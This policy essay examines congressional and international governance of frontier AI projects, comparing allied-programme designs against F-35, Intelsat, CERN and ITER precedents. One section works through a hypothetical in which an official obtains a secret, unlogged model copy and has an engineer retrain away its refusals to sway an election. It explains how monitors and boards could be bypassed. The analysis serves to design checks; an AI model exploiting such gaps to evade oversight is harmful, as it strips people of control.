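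The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as fairly passive until 1949, but later perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. It had about 20 staff. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit some decisions to the committee 30 days before acting, which gave the committee a chance to block them. The Supreme Court ended vetoes of this kind in 1983, so a new committee could not have the same power.

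The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy guarded its information closely. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but did not learn how many atomic weapons the country had until after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The joint committee's members also believed in nuclear power, and often pushed the Atomic Energy Commission to do more. Two scholars concluded in 1961 that the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had overseen it. Critics later accused the joint committee of promoting the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

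The committee made it much harder for the executive to keep secrets from it but did little to restrain the programme. A committee on AI would need some members who doubted the project and a duty to share what it learned with more of Congress.

Civilian control also came a year after the bomb, and the people who had built it accepted the change. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, opposed McMahon's bill because of its weak security rules and small military role (Atomic Archive), but Congress passed it. The bomb could not help him win that political dispute, whereas an AI that could plan a campaign, persuade voters and break into computers might be very useful to a director who did not want to give it up. Congress therefore could not safely wait until an AI project had succeeded before establishing civilian control.

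### An official asks for a private copy

In a hypothetical case, it is four months before an election, and a senior White House official asks the project's director for a private copy of the newest model with the usual activity logs switched off. The official wants to use it to find weaknesses in the opposition's campaign and to plan for a disputed result. The project has a board, risk monitors, auditors, a congressional committee, published refusal rules and companies that hold the weights of its older models.

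If the director refuses and tells the board, the request probably fails, because the official needs to avoid publicity. The president could replace the director, but the committee would want to know why. The request is much harder to stop if the director agrees to it.

If an official wanted to use a secret copy of the model to overturn an election, the risk monitors would notice nothing, because the model has already passed its checkpoints. The board would fail too, because the director could hide the copy from it or call the copy a strategic matter outside its remit. The refusal rules would delay the official, because the model would refuse to help until an engineer retrained the copy. Retraining takes little computing power, but it means another person knows the secret.

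That engineer could stop the plan by reporting it to a panel that was independent of the director and had the power to lock the copy. A panel chosen by the director would probably suppress the complaint. The engineer could also go to the committee if the law protected reports of political misuse. Under the Manhattan Project's rules, the engineer might have known only that somebody wanted a copy with different settings.

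Congress and the courts could act only after such a report. The committee could question the director in public and hold up the budget. But if the engineer told only a chair loyal to the president, the chair might drop the matter, as Truman dropped his inquiry in 1943. A court might order the project to delete the copy, but a full ruling could easily come after the election.

Two checks would work even if nobody disclosed the request. The first is to require a code from an office of Congress before the chips can run the copy of the model. The official would then have to explain what the copy was for, or lie about it. The second is to give the opposition access to older weights. This would not stop the request, but the opposition could use a model about ten months behind to look for the same weaknesses and fix them. This would help little if AI had improved enormously in those ten months.

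## What designs have been proposed for a joint programme of allied states?

If several states shared a programme, foreign governments could hold some of these checks, making them harder for a president to remove. Most designs for an allied programme start from an existing institution. Belfield models a US-led partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, while the Centre for Future Generations and Brundage borrow the name of CERN. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom would rather leave the work to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy.

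| Design | Members | Funding | Location | Who owns the models | Who decides | Role of companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield | The US and democratic allies | Governments, companies and investors | The US | Probably the partnership, which may send copies to licensed bodies | The US, after consulting the others | Partners and contractors |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly public | A central site and computing centres across Europe | The institution, which publishes or licenses them | A board of member states | Advisers, co-funders and licensees |
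| Brundage | The US and some allies, later all countries | Pooled money, chips and staff | One site or several | Left open | Many parties, with more approvals for bigger decisions | They gradually merge their frontier work |
| Forethought | Nine founders, then any state that buys in | Sale of shares | Half in the US, half in other founding states | The project | States, in proportion to their shares | Contractors and non-voting investors |
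| Bostrom | Any investor | Sale of shares | A host country, with some data centres abroad | The company | Shareholders and directors, within the host's laws | They run the whole effort |

### The F-35 as a model

Lockheed Martin developed the F-35 combat aircraft with money from the United States and eight partner countries, which joined in three tiers. Britain pledged about $2 billion and was the only country in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway each paid $125–175 million to join the third. Countries that contributed more got more access to the technology, a better chance of subcontracts and an earlier place in the queue for aircraft.

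Belfield prefers the fighter programme model to CERN because frontier AI has military uses. CERN and the International Space Station could include rival powers because they had little to do with weapons. A fighter programme keeps rivals out and leaves the final say with the US government.

The F-35 is also notorious for its cost. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft. By 2012 the estimate was $396 billion for 2,457, so the price of each aircraft had doubled. The first squadron was ready about five years late. Development accounted for about $55 billion of the 2012 estimate. Belfield gives $400 billion as the initial cost of research and development, but that is roughly the estimate for developing and buying the whole American fleet.

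An AI programme could not survive such delays as easily. A fighter that arrives five years late is still useful, but at the present rate the compute behind frontier models would grow about a thousandfold in that time. An air force also keeps the aircraft it has bought, even if it depends on America for parts and software, whereas a partner that reaches a model over the internet can lose access overnight. Paying in does not guarantee a place either. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish factories were making parts for the aircraft.

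### Belfield's five phases

The members of Belfield's proposed programme would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. They would supply what the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from France and Scandinavia. The data centres would all be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Belfield considers spreading the data centres over several countries, but expects this to slow training, weaken security and make it harder to prove to rivals that no secret training run is under way.

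The programme would grow in five phases:

1. Agreement on a pilot. The states commit money and choose a site and corporate partners. The current generation of chips will already have buyers, so they order the next one in advance.
2. Pilot. The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after the run.
3. Growth. If the pilot succeeds, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for newer chips and a larger run.
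4. Folding in other projects. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. Private training runs stay legal, but companies outside the partnership get each generation of chips late.
5. Agreements with adversaries. China stays out because of the risk of espionage, but the partnership shares information with it and may accept inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties.

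The partnership could share the finished model in two ways. It could let users in member countries access the model over the internet, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares the licensed bodies to nuclear power stations that get their fuel from one central enrichment plant, with inspectors watching for diversion. Sending out the weights would give each ally a copy that Washington could not simply switch off, but it would be somewhat less secure.

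The fourth phase looks harder now than when Belfield wrote in 2024. Belfield expected frontier training to cost more than almost any company could afford, which would have given companies a reason to join. The biggest companies have since shown they can pay for it themselves, and they would want a great deal in return for giving up their places in the queue for chips.

### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, where 1 is best:

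| Quality | Private | National | US-led allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders cannot steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it releases nothing until tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it does not encourage a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not risk violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
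| Not prone to misuse by those in charge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgement, supported by a few pages of argument, and Belfield says specialists disagree about them. Two of the allied project's first-place rankings are open to doubt.

One proposed design is meant to resist the misuse of AI, above all its use to concentrate power or weaken democracy. Belfield argues that several governments would debate the project in public and that allies would expect to see the evidence behind decisions. But the allies would have no vote. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by financial contribution, and expects Washington to avoid all three because it could be outvoted or blocked. An ally that objected could complain or leave. Leaving might reduce the chips or researchers available for the next model, but the existing model would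 stay in an American data centre under American guard.

By then, the fourth phase would also have removed most of the American competitors that might expose an abuse. A White House official who wanted a secret copy of the model would have to hide it from foreign partners as well as from the project's own staff. That offers some protection and is a reason to rank the allied project above a national one, but not a strong reason to rank it above several competing companies. Elsewhere in the same paper, Belfield describes a hardware lock. If allies held some of its codes, they could veto new training, though not the use of finished models.

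It is also doubtful that an allied project deserves first place for peacefulness. Belfield's best argument is that it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to plan a surprise attack in secret. The members would also have to tell one another when a training run was due to start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of this with China. That makes an allied project less alarming than a secret national one.

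But Belfield ranks private companies second, and it is hard to see why China would find the partnership less threatening than those companies. China now faces several American companies whose best models Chinese developers match within months. The partnership would include Taiwan and nearly all the makers of advanced chips, aim for a clear lead, and tighten the restrictions that keep those chips from China. Belfield concedes that adversaries could feel threatened. Inspections might reassure them, but these would come in the last phase, after the partnership has secured the chips.

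### A European institution and the limits of CERN

CERN's member states share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Each state pays according to its national income and has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention requires CERN to make its results public and to stay out of military work.

The Centre for Future Generations also proposes shared equipment, but would organise research on the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Such an agency hires outstanding programme directors, gives each of them a hard problem and a deadline, and lets them fund whoever can help. In the European version, a director would have three months to refine a plan with independent experts. An approved programme would run five to seven years, through a network of universities and companies or an in-house team. Work with possible military uses, such as cybersecurity,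 would almost always stay in-house. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as how models reach their answers.

ARPA-style agencies expect most of their bets to fail, and the Centre says that a success rate of about 10% could be enough. This approach suits research on new methods better than training a frontier model, which takes steady engineering and a new version every few months. The in-house teams would have to do the training, and they would need most of the hardware. About €25 billion of the budget would go on data centres, enough to pay for about three quarters of a gigawatt at the current price of $38 billion per gigawatt.

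A board with one representative from each member country would appoint the director and approve the largest releases. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on its contribution, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. The institute would publish the weights of its models while the risks were low, license more dangerous ones to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines and sell access. Other states could join as partial members, with no vote and no access to sensitive work. The institute would be a Joint Undertaking, like EuroHPC.

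The institute would have little in common with CERN. It would keep secrets, look for customers and compete with companies, none of which CERN has to do. CERN is also under less time pressure, because a physics discovery is worth nearly as much if it comes three years late. Bostrom points out that an international staff, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make theft very hard to prevent, which is not a concern in particle physics. CERN's gradual growth is the feature that transfers best. Its members decided on each larger accelerator after seeing the last one work, and Belfield's third phase copies this.

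European governments have agreed on a much smaller lab than the institute the Centre proposed. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that a public-private European Future AI Lab will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, about 3% of what the Centre asked for. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht complains that EU institutions announce lofty ambitions and then turn them into "massively underfunded subsidies" for speculative research.

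The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 28 co-authors argue in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that "AI bridge powers" could build competitive frontier models without the United States by pooling their computing power, researchers and data. By their count, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. All countries other than the United States and China therefore have at most a tenth combined. That could be enough to compete with a single American company, because several companies share the American total, but only if the countries diverted much of their compute from other users.

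### Merging the developers step by step

Brundage would start with the companies that already lead in AI. They and their governments would first design secure chips and data centres together, because a model built with pooled resources would otherwise be a very tempting target. Next they would pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. After completing these steps, they would combine chips, engineers and trade secrets to train systems far beyond human ability. Finally, they would spread the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the strongest model.

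The companies would commit their computing power gradually. One might contribute 1% and a second might match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. If they kept tripling their shares, each would reach 81% on its fifth turn. No company would have to take a large risk all at once, and a contract could make each pledge binding only when enough others had signed. The companies would probably need an exemption from competition law.

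Under Brundage's plan, the United States would lead at first, with the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with it) and the main chip-making states. Brundage wants China to join before long. This is the biggest difference from Belfield's plan, and it helps explain why he wants the project to be open about everything except the weights and some technical methods. The computers could be in a few places while many people had a say in how they were used. A member state with a secret project could use its vote to slow the others down, so some decisions might go to randomly chosen citizens.

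Brundage does not settle who would own and sell the models or whether armed forces could use them. Companies would want to know about ownership and sales before they contributed anything, and defence ministries would want to know about military use.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI everywhere else, but would not restrict narrower systems. Belfield's design would draw companies in by controlling the supply of chips, whereas the consortium depends on a worldwide ban. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether states would accept such a ban, so it is more useful as a description of where a merger might end up than as a plan for starting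 one.

### How Intelsat divided control

Intelsat is the best precedent for allies sharing a commercial technology that one of them dominates. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build a satellite network with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in 1964. Members invested in the network, paid to use it and earned a return on their investment. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent.

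Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% and could never fall below half. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to those of the United States. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as budgets or launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5%. Europe could therefore only delay these decisions.

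The Europeans accepted this because the agreement was temporary. They expected to have a stronger bargaining position once their technology caught up, and they did. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from Comsat. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Intelsat applied to AGI

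In MacAskill's design for Forethought, the nine founders are the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. It would own the results and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

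Members would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the number used to train GPT-4. Non-members that respected this limit would get cheap access to models and a share of the profits. Those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The other founders would also have physical means of stopping the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be on their territory, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would require six of the nine founders.

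The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept to the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other states and to companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Releasing a model or changing the rules for its behaviour would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

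The founders' consent is essential because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American share of the remaining votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority without any ally. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out this requirement, so the allies could lose their say over decisions the design is meant to share. MacAskill describes the specifics as "almost certainly off-base" and does not currently plan to take the work further.

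The comparison with Intelsat fails in several ways. Forethought notes that AGI would matter far more to armed forces, that governments have less experience of developing it, and that the United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites. The allies' stronger position might get them better terms but slow the negotiations. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their land, whereas an AI developer can sell its services almost anywhere without needing much from the host country.

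The most serious difference may be the timing of the renegotiation. Like the 1964 agreement, the new treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The Europeans could expect in 1964 to be stronger when they renegotiated, but the allies of a US-led project might be much weaker after it had built AGI, unless the kill switches and the divided weights still worked.

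### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential early book on superintelligence, thinks property law may protect foreign partners better than a new institution would. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under the host government's safety rules. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would then lose money if the host seized a company.

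Treaties, data centres abroad and a shared off switch could provide further protection. To operate the switch, each country in a group would regularly send a coded message to the data centres, which would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could halt the data centres by withholding their messages.

Part of Bostrom's case is about fairness. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Even if every American owned an equal part, the Gini coefficient of its ownership worldwide, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. But by the same method, the figure is about 0.91 for a project owned equally by the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries, about 9% of humanity. On this measure, an allied project could be as fair as global shareholding.

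Owning shares also doesn't necessarily give control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example includes shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If a company sold one-vote shares to the world and gave its founders the 1,000-vote kind, founders with one share in every thousand would have about half the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes, like shares, should ideally be spread widely. Anthropic's planned share sale would instead leave control with the founders.

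Shares also do not guarantee access to the models. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept its investment during the June 2026 shutdown but lost the use of Fable 5. Bostrom accepts that a host government may restrict exports of the strongest AI and that rivals would then have good reason to keep their own projects. He hopes only that a stake in the American companies would make those rivals race a little less hard.

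## Why is it hard for allied states to share such a programme?

In a joint programme, the United States would have to accept limits on a technology in which it leads, and its allies would have to pay for models that Washington could later withhold. The governments would also have to agree on voting, funding, access and secrecy. Governments have argued about all four before, over the atomic bomb and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France.

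### Votes

Belfield compares three ways of making decisions with those used by existing bodies. Under consensus, every member has to agree. With one vote per state, as in the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a simple majority decides. Under weighted voting, as in the International Monetary Fund, members that pay in more get more votes.

Requiring consensus protects every member, but consensus becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If each member independently objected to one proposal in ten, a group of five would agree on 59% of proposals and a group of nine on only 39%. In practice, governments bargain until the objector gives way, but that takes time, which matters when developers release new models every few months. Majority voting with one vote per state is quicker, but the United States could pay half the costs and still be outvoted by three small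 contributors.

Weighted votes avoid both problems, but they give the largest member control unless the threshold is high. In a hypothetical programme where country A holds 52% of the votes, B 18%, C 12%, D 10% and E 8%, A could pass any measure that needs only a simple majority.

| Votes needed | Whose support A needs | Who can block A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | Nobody's | Nobody |
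| Two thirds | B, or any two of C, D and E | B with any two of C, D and E |
| Three quarters | B and one other, or C, D and E together | B with any one other, or C, D and E together |
| 85% | B and any two of C, D and E | B alone, or any two of C, D and E |

A higher threshold gives the allies a joint veto. At two thirds that veto is weak, because A can win every vote by making a deal with B. This is a good reason for MacAskill's rule that major decisions also need the consent of six of the nine founders. A risks little at any of these thresholds, because the others hold only 48% between them and can't pass anything without it.

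Forethought found that Intelsat, which used a similar system, made most of its early decisions unanimously. Its members may have settled their differences before voting, but less was at stake in their disputes over satellites and telephone traffic than would be in a shared AI programme.

A member with a veto can block a decision but can't force one, so its power depends on what the treaty does by default. If the members have to vote before anyone shares a new model, that member can block the sharing by itself. If the treaty instead gives every member each new model on the same day unless three quarters of the votes go against it, that member needs its allies' help to cut anyone off. For an ally worried about access, this default could matter more than a few extra percentage points of the vote.

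### Who pays, and where the money goes

Suppose four allies are each deciding whether to put $10 billion into a shared model, and every $10 billion contributed brings each of the four $4 billion in benefits. If all of them pay, each receives $16 billion and comes out $6 billion ahead. If only three pay, the fourth still receives $12 billion, while the three that paid come out only $2 billion ahead. Whatever the others do, paying costs an ally $10 billion and brings it only $4 billion, so each would rather let the others pay, and if all four do that, the model isn't built.

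The usual remedy for free-riding is to exclude non-payers or delay their access. This works if the project sells access over the internet, but not if it publishes the model weights. Governments can also make their pledges conditional on one another. Belfield points out that sharing might also lower interest rates, because several governments would each borrow a moderate sum for a moderate bet, instead of one government borrowing an enormous sum for an enormous bet.

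Members also want their money spent at home. If four governments jointly build a machine with four identical parts, one experienced factory might make all four for $8 million each, while four national factories, each learning the job from scratch, would charge $12 million each. Splitting the work raises each government's share from $8 million to $12 million. But the $12 million goes to a domestic company, whereas three of the four governments would have sent their $8 million abroad. A minister who has to defend the budget may well prefer the more expensive machine.

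ITER's members chose something like the more expensive machine. Europe does about 45.5% of the work, according to the ITER Organization, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States do 9.1% each. The members deliver 90% of their contributions as finished parts and buildings instead of cash. The ITER Organization acknowledges that dividing the manufacturing among seven members adds complexity and that costs vary widely between countries. The members accept this partly because they want to build up their own fusion industries.

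The reactor's vacuum vessel consists of nine sectors that must fit together very precisely. South Korea was to supply four of them and Europe the rest. The ITER Organization's *2023 ITER annual report* says the project's 2016 schedule had become unworkable because of the pandemic, late delivery of parts that nobody had made before, difficulties in assembly, and defects in the vessel sectors and cooling pipes. The new schedule will require an extra €4.2 billion from the EU and the other funders of its ITER agency, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

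The division of labour cannot fairly be blamed for all of this, because a single country would also have faced a pandemic and had some very difficult parts to make. Assembly has since gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth sector in July, almost six months ahead of schedule.

An AI project could avoid ITER's worst problem, since its members would all buy much the same chips from the same few companies. Governments seeking jobs at home would instead press for data centres and the contracts to build them. Intelsat sensibly divided contracts in proportion to members' investment, but only if their companies matched the competition on price and quality.

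Contributing parts instead of money may have one political advantage, because a member that makes something the others need is harder to expel. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite the EU's sanctions. But Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme even though it made parts for the jet.

### Access, and what happened to Britain and Canada

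The history of the atomic bomb is the best evidence of what a leading state may do once a joint project has succeeded. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Britain started ahead. In 1941 British scientists set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb, and their government became the first to decide to make one. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were in the lead. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. The minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset", and by then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in.

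Britain and the United States finally pooled their efforts in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain also let the US president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. British scientists went to Los Alamos, where four of them led research groups, and a Welsh factory supplied nickel powder for enriching uranium. Canada provided uranium and heavy water and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal.

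The promises about postwar collaboration were generous and vague. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", but Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

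Britain then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, according to the State Department's Arneson in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project and was entitled to the results of the joint one. He also urged Canada's prime minister to take a strong position on what the memorandum meant, according to Acheson (1946) in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*.

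In August 1946 the U.S. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Act's penalties for revealing restricted data also covered the production of plutonium, which Britain wanted help with. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken while the bill was before Congress, and a section first titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Brown notes that the administration still had to disclose the Quebec Agreement to the new congressional committee in 1947.

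Under another clause of the act, any later treaty approved by the Senate, or any later agreement approved by Congress, would have overridden it. The wartime deals predated the act, were secret and had neither approval. Allies joining an AI project would therefore be wise to have their rights approved by Congress in precise terms, because "access to the model" could mean a weaker version, or the full version six months late.

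Even under a precise treaty, a state might withdraw from the programme. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a different kind of agreement, one that caps the size of training runs. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. In a shared programme, an ally whose models ran on the departing state's soil would need at least that long to replace the machines.

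The leading state could also stay in the project and secretly keep the best model for itself. Belfield expects the United States to have the most access, and admits that it may not want to share at all. To catch a hidden model, allied staff could compare the data centre's records with the models their governments had received. If the chips had spent three months on a training run and no new model had arrived, the staff could ask where it was. Forethought's draft treaty also suggests rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country, which would matter if the allies received a full copy that secretly favoured the host country.

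Britain responded to the 1946 act by secretly starting work on its own bomb in January 1947, and it tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only with the 1958 agreement, after the Soviet Sputnik launches had alarmed Washington and Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons alone. A 12-year wait would be too long for an ally shut out of an AI project.

### Secrets

Each country that joins a project brings in more people who might betray it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and his exposure in 1950 ended what chance there was of a new joint programme. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected to Moscow a year later.

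Belfield observes that several Americans also spied on the Manhattan Project, so excluding the British would not have kept it secret. The United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, and it could apply the same strict vetting to a shared AI programme. Belfield's plan also puts the data centres on American soil under American guard. Such a programme would not need much security to improve on today's companies. When Belfield wrote in 2024, none had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could be confident of stopping a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

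This arrangement makes the access problem worse, because allies would have to trust machines they neither host nor guard. Each copy of the weights held abroad would act as a check on Washington, but it would also give spies another target. Splitting encrypted weights among the founding countries, as MacAskill suggests, would help maintain that check and reduce the risk of theft, because a thief who stole one country's share would get a useless fragment. But a data centre needs the complete weights to run the model, so thieves would still target it.

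Vetting could also drive away the people a joint project is meant to attract. Many US government sites admit only citizens, and some refuse people with close relatives in hostile countries. Member states would need a common clearance system that let a Canadian or Korean researcher work on the same terms as an American, and the United States would have to trust other governments' checks.

### What allies can withhold

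The allies would have bargaining power because an American project would need their chip-making machines, chip factories, researchers and cheap electricity. Belfield argues that they could threaten to build a frontier project without the United States. Keeping their resources for themselves would strengthen their own project and slow the American one, which could reduce the American lead over China. The United States should therefore prefer to include them properly. As a possible starting point for an allied project, Belfield cites reports in 2024 that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years.

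Belfield also gives the best reason to doubt the threat. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw it, they would have to defend themselves or ask Britain and France to extend their nuclear guarantees, and Belfield thinks both are doubtful. The allies would also much rather join an American project than build their own.

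There are further reasons for doubt. The frontier lab that European governments have since agreed on has about 1% of that €100 billion. The most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines contain American components, so the US government can also restrict their sale. And the millions of chips already in American data centres would keep working under a ban on new ones.

MacAskill lists other threats allies could make, such as forbidding their citizens to work on American projects, closing their markets to American AI or selling chip-making equipment to China. He thinks governments might consider even steps this extreme if they believed that superintelligence was close and that they would otherwise lose all influence. He adds that the threats need not be very credible if the allies ask for little. In his design the United States would still control most decisions, so it would lose less by agreeing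 than by taking even a small risk of a break with its allies.

Britain once had this sort of leverage and used it badly. Under a deal of July 1946, Britain and the United States each received half of the newly available uranium ore. Britain's stocks grew far beyond its needs while the American programme ran short. In the settlement of January 1948, the United States obtained most of the ore and ended the Quebec Agreement, which had given Britain a veto over use of the bomb. Britain received information in nine agreed areas. Arneson concedes that the Americans then shared less than Britain would have liked, but by then Britain had run down its spare uranium. Allies that supply an AI project would do better to deliver in stages, making each shipment of equipment conditional on access to the latest model.

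Allied states would do better to negotiate together. European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. MacAskill recommends that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States.

### Trust since 2025

Recent events have given allies reasons to want such a coalition. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which some 60 countries supported. That September they signed a technology agreement that covered AI, but the United States suspended it in December over unrelated trade disputes, even though Britain had sided with Washington in Paris.

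The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models was more serious than the chip limits of January 2025, because it made no exception for allies, while the chip limits had spared close partners. The US government has also reportedly asked American labs to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. An allied government that has seen this will want more than a promise to be consulted.

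The United States does still cooperate with allies when it needs something from them. In December 2025 it signed Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and others. This fits Belfield's view that control of the supply chain gives allies some influence, but the declaration covers minerals and factories and doesn't give its signatories a vote on decisions about AI models.

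Middle powers have talked a lot about working together but have put little money into it. Hoos and Irgens call Europe a "technological vassal" of a few American companies, and both they and Bengio's group have called for shared projects. So far, though, most governments are paying for their own plans. South Korea has $3.5 billion for its new frontier programme, the planned European lab has a little over €1 billion and Britain's Sovereign AI fund has £500 million. Combined, the three would have about $5.3 billion, enough to cover about seven weeks of Anthropic's computing.

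They would then face the same disputes as an American-led group, but without a dominant member to settle them. South Korea would want the chips in South Korea, and France would presumably want a large role for Mistral. But no member could easily do without the others, which might make their promises more reliable than Washington's.

### An inspection body instead?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes think a joint project is a distraction. They would rather governments agreed on red lines now and then set up an inspection body like the IAEA. In their view, governments already know enough to forbid the most dangerous kinds of development and mainly lack the will and means to enforce a ban. They think the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI is one more lab that trails the frontier and does little for safety. A version that merged the leading companies and paused the race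 would help much more, but the companies would resist.

Belfield proposes both a joint project and an International AI Agency, which would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the EU have formed. The agency would first test frontier models, then agree safeguards and check that countries followed them, and later try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Members of the joint project would need records of every training run to monitor one another, and could help outside inspectors by showing them some of those records.

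The two institutions might compete for the attention of the same ministers and the few experts who understand the subject. They do not obviously compete for money, since testing models and visiting data centres cost far less than training a frontier model.

A bigger difficulty is that an inspection body and a joint project need different members. An inspection body can do little about the race unless China joins, whereas Belfield's project keeps China out and controls the supply of chips. Beijing might reasonably see inspectors sent by the project's members as a way of protecting those members' lead. Finke suggests that states accepted the IAEA's intrusive inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Governments that believed as strongly in the dangers of AI would find it easier to agree on inspections. China would be more likely to accept them before its rivals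 had built a joint project than afterwards.
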